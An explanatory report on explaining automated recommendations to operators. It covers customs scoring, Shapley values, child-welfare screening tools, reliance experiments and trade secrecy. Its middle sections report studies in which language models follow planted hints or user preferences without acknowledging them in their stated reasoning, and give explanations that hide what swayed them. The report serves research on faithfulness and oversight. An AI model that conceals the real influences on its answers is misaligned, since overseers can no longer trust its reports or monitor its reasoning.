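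According to Arunkumar V, a correction can reverse a decision only if it changes at least one fact in every minimal set, meaning a set of facts that is enough for the decision but would not be if any fact were removed. The example shipment has one such set, containing all three facts, so changing any one of them far enough would reverse the recommendation. If the declared value had been 80 per cent below the benchmark, the score would have been 9, and the low value would have been enough when combined with either the new importer or the flagged route. If an officer then found that the importer was an old firm, the score would drop by 3 points to 6, and the system would still recommend inspection.

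This situation is common in eligibility and access rules. In six of the seven rule systems that Arunkumar V tested, at least 95 per cent of the denials with several reasons had no single true reason that a person could fix to reverse the decision.

### Similar past cases and confidence estimates

A system can also show the officer similar earlier shipments and what inspectors found. The officer might learn that 6 of 20 similar shipments broke a rule. Comparing cases is closer to how experienced inspectors think than reading a list of weights, and it gives the officer real outcomes to consider. But the examples don't explain the model's score unless the model works by comparing cases. The provider also has to decide what "similar" means, because two shipments may match on all three inputs but differ in the one respect that matters, such as what is in the boxes.

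A related technique tries to identify which training records most influenced an output. *SoK* (2026), a review by Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, notes that this usually requires access to the model and its training process, so an outside deployer could rarely do it alone.

A confidence estimate gives the chance that the recommendation is right. Estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 30 of every 100 shipments given an estimate of 30 per cent turn out to break a rule. Providers can check this only on past cases with recorded outcomes. American inspectors in the 1980s left most entries unexamined, so nobody knew for certain what was in them. Because calibration is an average over many shipments, a calibrated estimate may still be poor for an unusual one.

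Confidence figures from language models need particular care. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026), Rastogi recorded a model's written answer and the probability it gave each option when forced to reply with a single letter. In one case, the model switched its written answer to an option whose probability had risen only from 5.5 to 7.9 per cent. The two measures often moved in opposite directions when Rastogi changed which candidate's profile received an added sentence.

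*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey by Zhang, An and colleagues, groups explanations by the question they answer, such as "why", "what if" and "how to". The table groups explanations for the customs officer in the same way.

| Form | What the officer sees | Question it answers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7; inspect at 6 | Why? | Whether the weights suit this shipment |
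| Rule list | Rule 1 applied | Why? | How close the case was |
| LIME | Importer and route mattered here; small changes in value did not | Why? | Behaviour further from this case |
| Shapley values | 2.4, 1.8 and 1.5 above an average of 1.3 | Why is the score higher than usual? | The threshold, and what would change the result |
| Counterfactual | No inspection if the value were less than 20 per cent below | How could the result have differed? | Other changes that would also be enough |
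| Similar cases | 6 of 20 similar shipments broke a rule | What happened before? | How the model reached 7 |
| Confidence | 30 per cent chance of a violation | How likely is a problem? | Which facts to check |

The points are the most useful of these for the officer with the renamed importer, because the officer can redo the sum. An officer who subtracted the same input's Shapley value of 2.4 from 7 would get 4.6, but the corrected score is 4.

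### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that high-stakes decisions shouldn't rely on explanations added to unreadable models. She reasons that if an explanation matched the model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong in some cases. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong one time in ten, and the operator can't tell when.

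Rudin also rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate, at least for data arranged in tables with meaningful columns. American courts, for example, have used a proprietary tool called COMPAS to estimate the risk of reoffending. Rudin and colleagues produced a list of three short rules, based on age, sex and past offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS on data from one Florida county.

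Rudin also argues that a readable model is easier for operators to combine with what they know from elsewhere, and that it lets them notice mistyped inputs. Rudin therefore proposes that nobody use an unreadable model for a high-stakes decision if a readable one performs as well.

Even developers of explanation methods accept part of this. Lundberg and Lee write that "the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself", but add that complex models are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. Their argument is most convincing for images and text, since no points system can find a hidden package in an X-ray of a railway wagon. Rudin answers that developers can build readable structure into image networks too, for instance by having them compare parts of an image with stored examples.

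Another reply is that a readable model may still be too complex to use. No call screener could work through a list of 300 weights in the few minutes available. Deployers may also have no choice of model. A customs authority that has already bought an unreadable system can still run LIME on it, and might find a fault like the one in the newsgroup program.

Rudin's case seems strongest for systems like the invented customs score. When a model has a few meaningful inputs, its points explain a recommendation better than LIME or Shapley values do, and the provider should have to show that a more complex model is worth the loss of readability. Confidentiality is still a problem, because a readable model helps the officer only if the officer is allowed to read it, and a simple model is easy to copy.

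### Language models that put reasons into words

A language model can describe a recommendation that another system made, or it can explain its own.

In the first part, the language model often receives Shapley values and turns them into a paragraph. Van den Bulck and colleagues tested five language models on 400 unfavourable decisions about loans, jobs and education. They gave each one the three most important inputs with their Shapley values and checked the text against them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 described the direction of an input's influence correctly 98.6 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, did so 71.2 per cent of the time.

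In 86 per cent of the errors, the text presented a point in the person's favour as a reason for the refusal. For a third of the students, the prediction was unfavourable even though all three main inputs favoured them. In these cases, two of the models generated texts that presented good points as risks and described students who had never failed a class as having "faced challenges in the past". An operator would probably find texts with these errors more convincing than accurate ones, because the reasons given agree with the recommendation.

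Written rules don't prevent such failures. Arunkumar V gave 20 language models the full rules and a refused request, and asked them to explain the refusal. An explanation passed if changing the facts in it could reverse the refusal. Five recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, passed on 92 to 99 per cent of refusals that had several reasons. Their average fell to 84 per cent on refusals with four or more separate reasons. Smaller open models passed on 23 to 70 per cent.

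When Arunkumar V withheld the rules from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, its pass rate fell from 97 to 58 per cent. The decision and the request had not changed, so its explanations were presumably based on guesses about the rules. A deployer that hides its rules from the software writing its explanations can also expect guesses that read well.

When a language model makes the recommendation itself, there may be no formula from which to compute reasons. Providers then rely on the evidence the model cites or on its stated reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. An operator can use citations to check whether a document supports a claim, but not whether the document influenced the recommendation, which researchers test with different methods.

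Stated reasoning can be unfaithful in two ways. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) calls an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer, and unsound if it cites something that did not. The customs note about declared weight was unsound, and the one that mentioned only the low value was incomplete. Incompleteness is harder for an operator to notice because everything on the screen may be true.

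### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers measure how incomplete a model's stated reasoning is by adding a hint to a question. They ask the model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a suggestion that a certain answer is right. If the model switches to that answer without mentioning the hint, its stated reasoning has left out what caused the switch.

In 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Young repeated the test on 12 openly available models. When a hint changed their answer, they acknowledged it 39.7 to 89.9 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Such rates depend partly on how the responses are classified. Three methods gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 responses.

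Young also found, using a keyword search, that about 87.5 per cent of the working texts acknowledged a hint but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers did. Operators may therefore miss the acknowledgement, because many products show them only the answer or a summary of the working.

More recent models still don't always acknowledge the hints they follow. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026), by Dhoot, Hao and Roe, tested eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on questions that each model could normally answer correctly, with a wrong answer placed in the data surrounding the question. Every model followed some of these hints without acknowledging them, at a rate 3 to 38 percentage points higher than the rate at which it chose the same wrong answer with no hint. GPT-5.5 had the highest figure.

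When the hint took work to decode, such as a sum whose remainder gave the number of the wrong answer, unacknowledged use fell almost to the no-hint level for most models. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints but nearly always wrote out the calculation. Dhoot and colleagues conclude that stated reasoning is more dependable when the model can't reach the result without writing down its steps. By that logic, stated reasoning is most likely to omit simple influences, such as a colleague's opinion at the top of a case file.

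Whether a model records an influence on its answer also depends on where the influence comes from. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), by Gema, Rajani and colleagues, tested 15 open models on questions where the user's known preferences, such as political views, might sway the answer. The preferences appeared in identical words either in the user's message or through a tool that retrieved emails, notes and similar material. When an answer followed the preference, every model was less likely to record the decision to follow it if the preference came through the tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points.

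An intelligence analyst's assistant would get most of its material from retrieved documents, so these gaps could be a problem where sources are most sensitive. Gema and colleagues instructed the models to attribute everything relevant to its source. With this instruction, a related gap, in how often models followed a preference without recording the decision, narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For some of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the reasoning became less complete when the preference came from the user.

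Hint experiments use artificial cues chosen to mislead the model, so their percentages don't measure how often ordinary explanations are incomplete. But they do show that an operator can't assume something had no influence just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

### Testing reasons by changing the case

A more general test asks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model would do in a slightly different case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by Mayne, Kang and colleagues, applied it to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. These models made predictions about things like heart disease, income and staff leaving their jobs. Other models then predicted what the first models would say about similar people, first without the explanation and then with it.

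The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, for example, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30 per cent. Mayne and colleagues found gains of 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those that other models, even stronger ones, wrote for the same answers. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about how the model decides.

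However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight and kill four men, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes of the two groups, it chose to swerve. An operator who had read only the first explanation would have no reason to suspect that sex affected the choice.

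Rastogi's experiment tested one stated reason at a time. Small open models chose among several candidates, such as films, and named a fact missing from the profile of one they had rejected. About 32 per cent of the specific complaints were false because the profile contained the supposedly missing fact. When a complaint was true, Rastogi added the missing fact and asked the model to choose again. Three of the models switched to the rejected candidate more often than they did after an irrelevant sentence was added, which suggests that the stated reason had some influence. The effect was not statistically significant in three other models.

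Researchers have also tried reading a model's internal activity directly. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues from Anthropic and its fellows programme tested three tools that do this. Claude Opus 4.8 was asked to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change another model's behaviour, and none of the tools improved its predictions. The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever presented the feature as a cause of the behaviour.

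Karvonen and colleagues found causes by making edits and rerunning the model. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When they renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had caused it.

A deployer could offer operators the same test. An analyst who doubts a recommendation could have the system run the case several times with a particular document and several times without it. If the recommendation changes, the document mattered, even if the stated reasoning doesn't mention it. If the recommendation stays the same, the document may still have mattered, because another document could contain the same information. The test takes extra computing time and can't cover every combination of documents, but it doesn't depend on the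 model's explanation of its own reasoning.

For systems with a formula or written rules, it is safer to compute the reasons first and use the language model only to phrase them. When Arunkumar V gave three smaller models the complete list of reasons, their explanations passed the test 95 per cent of the time on average. Software can then compare the finished text with the computed reasons before an operator sees it. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a second language model to extract the claims from each text for such a comparison. Its extractions were fully correct for 94 of the 100 texts they checked by hand.

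## Whether explanations help operators decide better

Even a faithful explanation is useful to an operator only if it leads to better decisions. Researchers test this by giving people tasks with known answers and comparing their decisions with and without explanations. In several recent experiments, people who saw explanations accepted more recommendations, including more of the wrong ones. Evidence from real work comes from Allegheny County, where call screeners saw a score but no explanation.

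### Measuring reliance

Suppose the customs officer judges 100 shipments alone, then sees the system's recommendation for each and may change the judgment. Inspectors later open every shipment to find the right answers. The officer's initial judgments are right for 70 shipments, and the system's recommendations are right for 80.

| Officer's first judgement | System | Shipments | What the officer then does | Right in the end |
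|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps the judgement | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches on 12 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the judgement on 4 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps the judgement | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 76 |

With the system's help, the officer gets 76 right, which is better than working alone but worse than always following the system. An officer who always knew whether to trust the system or their own judgment would get 90 right.

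The system is wrong on 20 shipments, and the officer ends up agreeing with it on 16 of them, so overreliance is 80 per cent. It is right on 80, and the officer rejects 8 of those recommendations, so underreliance is 10 per cent. Two other rates cover only the shipments on which the officer and the system initially disagreed. The officer switches to the system's advice on 12 of the 20 where it is correct and 6 of the 10 where it is incorrect, so both rates are 60 per cent.

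Suppose the screen adds a persuasive explanation. The officer now switches to correct advice on 16 of the 20 shipments and to incorrect advice on all 10. The officer still decides 76 shipments correctly, but overreliance has risen to 100 per cent. This change would not show up in accuracy alone, and the rise in agreement with the system, from 88 to 96 shipments, would look like progress.

Measuring overreliance also requires a baseline, because people make some of the same mistakes without advice, and only the increase in errors can be due to the AI. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best*, asked 95 people to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. On items where the AI was wrong, participants who saw no AI advice were wrong 52 to 54 per cent of the time. When participants saw the AI's verdict, the error rate on these items rose to 66 per cent for trained tutors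 and 76 per cent for other participants.

### Why trust ratings are a poor substitute

Many researchers ask people how much they trust a system. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, argue that the answers don't show whether people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice. People may trust a system because it usually agrees with them, or distrust one that their job requires them to follow.

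Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies since 2018 that measured this ability objectively. The changes tested, which included explanations, improved it in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, so they provide little evidence about experienced operators.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of a prediction from the effect of its explanation. Their 27 participants solved up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. For each puzzle, they answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation, and could revise their own answer after each. The explanation was either a paragraph from a language model or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had mattered most to the AI.

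| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but did not raise their confidence. The explanation made them more confident without improving their accuracy. Participants would probably have done much better by copying the AI, which the researchers had told them was right about 76 per cent of the time.

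The sample was small, but a second experiment with 100 people gave a similar result. Each person solved ten puzzles, and the AI was right on six. People working alone got 24.6 per cent right. Those who saw the AI's answer got 53.5 to 60.5 per cent. Also showing them a paragraph, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference.

When the AI was wrong, people who had read a paragraph found the right answer 16.2 per cent of the time, against 37.5 per cent for people who had seen probabilities. The differences between groups on this measure narrowly missed statistical significance. A simple rule might have beaten all the groups. Cohen and colleagues calculated afterwards that accepting the AI's answer when its top probability was well ahead of the next one, and otherwise keeping the person's, would have given 69.5 per cent.

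A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues similarly found that explanations listing features or rules often add no benefit beyond that of the prediction alone. The meta-analysis predates explanations written by today's language models. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, who cite it, tested such explanations in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026).

### Persuasive explanations

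The study's 320 participants predicted whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Each participant judged 20 cases and saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o for each. Some saw nothing else, and others also read an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

Accuracy barely differed between these groups. People followed the AI significantly more often when they read a neutral explanation than when they saw only the prediction, and much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong. The extremely persuasive texts raised reliance less, perhaps because readers found them unconvincing. People also took longer to decide when they read these texts. GPT-4o is an old model, but Marusich and colleagues compared its explanations with those of newer models and do not expect newer ones to change the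 results much.

The explanations used only facts that participants could already see in the table, so they could add an argument for the prediction but no new evidence about the case. This may be why they changed how often participants agreed with the prediction without helping them judge when to agree.

In the tutoring experiment, written reasons likewise increased overreliance and reduced underreliance, but did not significantly improve accuracy. Tutors took about 10 seconds per item with reasons and 6 without. The extra four seconds would hardly matter to a child-protection team, but they are a noticeable part of the half-minute a Lithuanian customs analyst has for each wagon.

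Training also did not stop people from using the advice poorly. The AI was right 80 per cent of the time, and both the tutors and the untrained participants scored below that in every condition. The tutors did slightly worse overall because they more often overrode the AI when it was right.

### Drone alerts by dashboard and by chatbot

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of presenting the same evidence. The 57 participants, who all had some experience of AI, checked 20 alerts, six of them wrong, from a system that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the system's verdicts. A second could open a dashboard with feature attributions, counterfactuals and a tool for changing the inputs, and a third could question a chatbot that drew on the same material.

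| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the system | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to the system's verdict when it was right and they were wrong | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept their own judgement when it was right and the system was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

The explanations improved accuracy here, but they also made people much more likely to give up a correct judgement. The system was right on 70 per cent of the alerts, and anyone who accepted every verdict would have matched that score, so deference alone could account for most of the improvement. If the system had been wrong more often, the same deference might have made decisions worse.

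Participants rated the chatbot as slightly more useful than the dashboard and trusted the two about equally, even though chatbot users kept their correct judgements less than half as often as dashboard users. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers made people less inclined to inspect the underlying data.

### Reasons that operators can check

Written explanations did help in a third experiment by Cohen and colleagues. Eighty people answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with help from ChatGPT-5. The researchers again chose questions so that the AI was right on six out of ten.

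| What people saw | Accuracy | Accepted the AI's answer when right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With the AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the group that read the AI's explanations did better than the AI's own score of 60 per cent. This is probably because the question contained everything needed to check the argument, so a careful reader could find the faulty step. Comparing a paragraph with a visual pattern is harder. Even so, people failed to correct more than half of the AI's mistakes.

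An intelligence analyst who can open the documents behind a summary is in a similar position to the law-school group, but a customs officer who reads only that a route is "high-risk" has nothing to check.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four kinds of explanation on simulated security alerts. Twelve security analysts and 12 graduate students each classified four alerts with each kind. They classified 65 per cent correctly with a confidence display, 71 per cent with written reasons, 78 per cent with counterfactuals, and 82 per cent with a confidence bar and reasons they could choose to open.

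Counterfactuals took the most effort and time, but one analyst called them the clearest way to test the AI's logic. Novices sometimes accepted written reasons uncritically. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, a security company, and calls the design advice preliminary because the sample was small. The experiment also had no group without explanations, so it can rank the four kinds but can't show that any of them is better than a recommendation alone.

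Air traffic controllers have used the reasons displayed for software agents' decisions to find specific misjudgements. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while watching two agents direct simulated traffic. For each aircraft, the display marked the other aircraft that the agent treated as constraints. It also showed one agent's plans.

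The controllers saw that the simpler agent, Hawk, had marked an aircraft because a faster one was behind it. The speed difference was only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing", so they concluded that Hawk was being too cautious. They could judge this because the display used concepts from their own work. The agent that showed complete plans for every flight was harder to follow, and one comment was that it was "a lot to interpret".

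This preliminary study shows that an operator can diagnose a fault from the facts an agent used, without seeing its formula. The controllers also lost confidence in agents whose actions they could follow but considered poor, which is reasonable when a transparent system performs badly. The study has no accuracy figures, so it can't show how many errors the controllers missed.

### What Allegheny's call screeners knew

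Allegheny County has used its family screening tool since August 2016. According to Allegheny County DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024), the county aims to miss fewer children at risk, investigate fewer families unnecessarily and make screeners' use of data more consistent. A screener takes the call, looks up the family's records, runs the tool and makes a recommendation to a supervisor, who decides. If the score makes investigation the default, the supervisor must go through an override process to close the case instead.

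Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine call screeners and four supervisors. Their AI tool showed them a score from 1 to 20 or a message about mandatory screening, without giving reasons. Most knew very little about the tool's inputs, and few could recall any authoritative explanation of them or their weights.

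The county deliberately withheld this information because the tool's designers and administrators worried that staff who understood the model would adjust the data they entered to get the score they wanted. Yet the county published detailed documentation of the tool online, including the information left out of staff training.

The staff tried to work out how the model scored cases. They bet on what a score would be and discussed scores that surprised them. Some ran the tool with a relative left out of a case, then ran it again with the relative included. Kawakami and colleagues compared what the staff came to believe with the published model.

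| What staff believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| More past reports raise the score | Correct |
| More contact with public services raises it | Partly correct; some health and criminal records raised it, but the model had stopped using welfare records in 2018 |
| More people in the report raise it | Partly correct; more parents, victims and alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
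| Younger victims get higher scores | Largely correct |
| The new allegation makes little or no difference (some staff) | The model had used the broad type of allegation since 2018 |

These guesses affected decisions. Staff discounted a high score if they thought it came from repeated reports by parents in a custody dispute. That is sensible if the guess is right, but the score might have been high for another reason. One supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs. Such surprises led some staff to think the tool was unreliable, and one screener compared using it to "religious faith".

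Kawakami and colleagues doubt that the secrecy prevented manipulation. One participant reported holding back when entering types of allegation, to avoid raising the score unfairly. They also found that the secrecy left staff distrustful and poorly equipped to use the tool.

Some staff who distrusted the scores still followed high ones against their own judgement to avoid criticism. An internal analytics team discussed at monthly meetings how often staff overrode the default of investigation. One screener said that the tool had never changed their recommendation, but the researchers then watched a high score change it. In such a workplace, frequent agreement with the recommendations is poor evidence that operators find them convincing.

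Several workers wanted to know which factors had raised or lowered a score, and one suggested listing the top three. They found scores between about 10 and 14 especially hard to use and generally ignored them. But knowing the factors would not have settled every disagreement with the model, because it predicted whether the county would remove a child within two years, while screeners were mainly looking for immediate danger.

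A list of factors can also mislead operators. MIT LIDS's *making machine learning more useful to high stakes decision makers* describes a prototype that shows child-welfare screeners how each factor affects a score. Three earlier reports of abuse might appear to lower a child's risk, because the average child in the database has more. A screener might then distrust a model that is working correctly. The customs system could cause the same confusion. If a declared value were 5 per cent below the benchmark, its Shapley value would be 0.5 × (0.5 − 1) = −0.25, so slight undervaluation would seem to make the shipment safer. A note giving the average would help operators interpret the Shapley value.

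### When the scores were wrong

A software fault in the Allegheny tool let researchers see how screeners responded to wrong scores. Some database queries returned zero instead of details of a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction. Most of the displayed scores were correct or nearly correct.

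When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff sent investigators in almost 60 per cent of the cases where the correct score was higher, and in about 30 per cent of the others. These decisions seem to have been sound. After visiting the families, the county opened a case or provided services for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, but for only 15 per cent of the others.

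Staff were less successful at correcting scores that were too high. They investigated 66 per cent of the cases the tool marked as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it marked as mandatory by mistake. At lower scores, exaggerated risk made little difference to their decisions. The system therefore protected better against missing a child in danger than against investigating a family unnecessarily.

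The staff managed this without any explanation of the scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute it partly to the staff's access to the calls and the original records, which contained the history the tool had misread. Kawakami and colleagues later watched staff use such knowledge. In one case a father had raised the score, but the screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child.

Experience working without the tool may also have helped. By the time of the interviews, four of the nine screeners had never done the job without it. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of call screening, advises agencies with high staff turnover to find ways to preserve institutional knowledge when they introduce algorithms.

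Screeners can override a wrong score without finding the fault that caused it. De-Arteaga and colleagues think screeners might have noticed the false zeros if the tool had displayed its inputs. But the screeners might also have trusted the display and stopped opening the original records, which would have made them worse at catching scores that were too low. Nobody has tested which effect would have been stronger.

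GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that workers using their discretion made decisions with smaller racial disparities than the tool's scores would have produced. One worker dismissed a ten-year-old prison sentence as irrelevant to the current report, a kind of judgement that a total score can't convey.

### What the Colorado trial adds

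The Colorado workers were better informed than Allegheny's screeners. They knew their tool's candidate inputs, although they got no reasons for individual scores. Their training also included examples of cases that the score should not decide, such as a child with no earlier reports but a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the agency to investigate.

In a trial covering 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills randomly chose which families' scores the teams could see. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21 per cent lower among children whose scores were available, although the overall rate of investigation did not change. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046).

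The teams' notes suggest that the scores led them to discuss information the model lacked, such as a recent change in the family. Grimon and Mills connect this to a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which found that combining people with AI tends to help when the people would do better than the AI alone. The Colorado workers had an advantage because only they knew the new allegation.

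The trial is good evidence that a score without local reasons can improve decisions. But none of the teams received reasons and all of them knew the inputs, so the trial can't show whether reasons would have added anything or how much knowing the inputs mattered.

### Partial explanations

Few experiments have tested partly secret explanations. None of the experiments above took a complete explanation, removed the confidential part and measured how decisions changed. In Colorado, the list of inputs in the final model was kept secret from every team. Allegheny's screeners had almost no official information, and no comparison group had more.

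The tutoring study provides the closest experimental evidence. One version of the AI's advice only highlighted the relevant words, without explaining why they mattered. Highlighting did not significantly increase overreliance, whereas written reasons did, and accuracy was about the same with both. A less complete explanation therefore isn't necessarily worse, though participants could already read any information the highlighting left out.

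A customs authority could test this directly by randomly assigning officers to one of three screens. The first would show all the points, the second would replace the route with "restricted information: 2 points", and the third would show only the total of 7. Some test shipments would have an importer wrongly marked as new, and others would have a route that should no longer be on the flagged list.

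Officers using either of the first two screens could catch the mistake about the importer, but only those who saw the full points would have a reason to question the route. The difference in errors caught would measure how many more errors officers miss because of the secrecy, and the authority could weigh that against the harm from disclosure. The test would also show whether officers defer to a line simply because it is marked "restricted".

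### Which content helps people catch errors

The evidence best supports giving operators facts about the case that they can check against another source. Allegheny's staff had the calls and the records, and the air traffic controllers could see the aircraft and their speeds. For the customs officer, "new importer" is such a fact, because the officer can look up the firm's history. Most of the evidence comes from observing people at work or in simulations, so it is less certain than evidence from a randomised trial, but the people observed were trained staff doing realistic tasks.

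Operators who know a system's limits can look for the information it lacks. The Colorado training taught operators such limits, but the trial did not test the training separately. Marusich and colleagues also cite a 2025 experiment by Bo and colleagues in which a permanent disclaimer tended to improve people's reliance on a language model. Stating a specific limit, such as "this score ignores the weight of the goods", would probably help more than a general warning that the system makes mistakes.

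The evidence on whether showing uncertainty improves decisions is mixed. An earlier experiment by Marusich and others found that adding uncertainty information led to better decisions than predictions alone. Cohen and colleagues found that probabilities looked promising for visual puzzles but not for logic questions, and Rajhans found that a confidence display alone gave the lowest accuracy of the four options. A confidence figure also has to be calibrated. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately chose alerts on which the system's confidence did not indicate whether it was right, and an operator who relied on such a figure would be misled.

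Explanations that flag missing data have the least direct evidence. The Allegheny fault shows why they matter, since a false zero looks the same as a clean record. If the software could detect that a query had failed, it could display "records unavailable" instead of "no earlier reports," and screeners would know when to check by hand. None of the experiments here tested such a display.

When a fluent explanation repeats facts already on the screen or describes something the reader can't check, it seems mainly to persuade. It can help when the reader can test each step, as in the logic questions. A deployer could find out whether its own explanations help or mainly persuade by including some wrong recommendations in training exercises and comparing how often operators accept them with and without the explanations.

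## Why rules and data are withheld, and when that is justified

Operators catch errors most reliably when they can check the facts behind a recommendation, but some of those facts may be confidential. Organisations usually give one of four reasons for withholding them: the information is a trade secret, it might help people game the system, it might warn the target of an investigation, or it is someone else's personal data. All four can justify withholding information from the public, but they are weaker reasons for withholding it from an operator, who normally has a duty of confidentiality.

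### Trade secrets

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the EU's highest court, quotes the definition of a trade secret from a 2016 directive. Information qualifies only if it meets all three of these conditions:

- it is secret, meaning that people who normally deal with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily obtain it
- it has commercial value because it is secret
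- the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

In the invented customs system, the weights 3, 2 and 0.5 could meet this test if the software company guards them and a rival would gain from having them. The list of flagged routes probably would not meet it, because the customs authority doesn't sell the list and the list's value lies in catching smugglers. The authority therefore needs another ground for withholding it.

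Margoni and King (2026), in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*, argue that only a small part of the information behind an AI system is likely to qualify as a trade secret. They report that courts in EU countries routinely reject vague claims, such as that "all company information" is secret. Training data that anyone could collect from the web would probably not qualify either. A developer's method for selecting the data might qualify, as might a private collection of annotated medical images. On this view, the software company would have to specify what is secret about its customs model rather than claim the whole product.

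Providers have practical reasons to prefer trade secrecy to patents. A patent stops everyone else from using an invention, but only for 20 years, whereas a trade secret lasts as long as its owner can keep it. Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017) explains that software is not always patentable and that patents are expensive to obtain and enforce. However, trade secret law does not protect against a rival who works out the secret independently or by taking the product apart. Providers therefore have reason to worry about explanations that would let a rival reconstruct their models.

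The main weakness of this ground is that the company claiming a secret is usually the first to judge whether it has one. Margoni and King note that courts tend to settle the question only afterwards, in litigation between unequal parties, so a doubtful claim can keep information withheld for years. Similarly, Gauci, a practising lawyer, argues in *Secrecy Without Oversight* that Article 78 of the AI Act lets regulators demand only what is strictly necessary, while a company can often delay them just by asserting confidentiality. This is more a prediction than a finding, because Gauci gives no example of a provider blocking a regulator in this way under the Act.

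The CJEU has ruled that trade secrecy cannot automatically override a person's right to information about an automated decision. But only the affected person can invoke that right, not the operator.

### Contracts that keep deployers uninformed

Information qualifies as a trade secret only if the provider takes reasonable steps to protect it, and Margoni and King include contractual restrictions among those steps. A contract can let the deployer's staff see the secret but forbid them to pass it on, or it can withhold the secret from them altogether, as the agreement in Colorado did with the child-protection tool's final inputs. Either would help to meet this requirement, so a provider can't fairly say that trade-secret law obliges it to keep operators uninformed.

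Information can also get lost along a chain of suppliers, even if nobody in the chain decided that officers should not know it. Article 53 of the AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to give companies that build on it the information they need to comply with the Act. Margoni and King point out that the same article protects the developer's trade secrets. Suppose the software company uses another firm's language model to write notes for the customs officer. If that firm won't disclose a known weakness of the model, the software company can't warn the authority, and the authority can't warn the officer.

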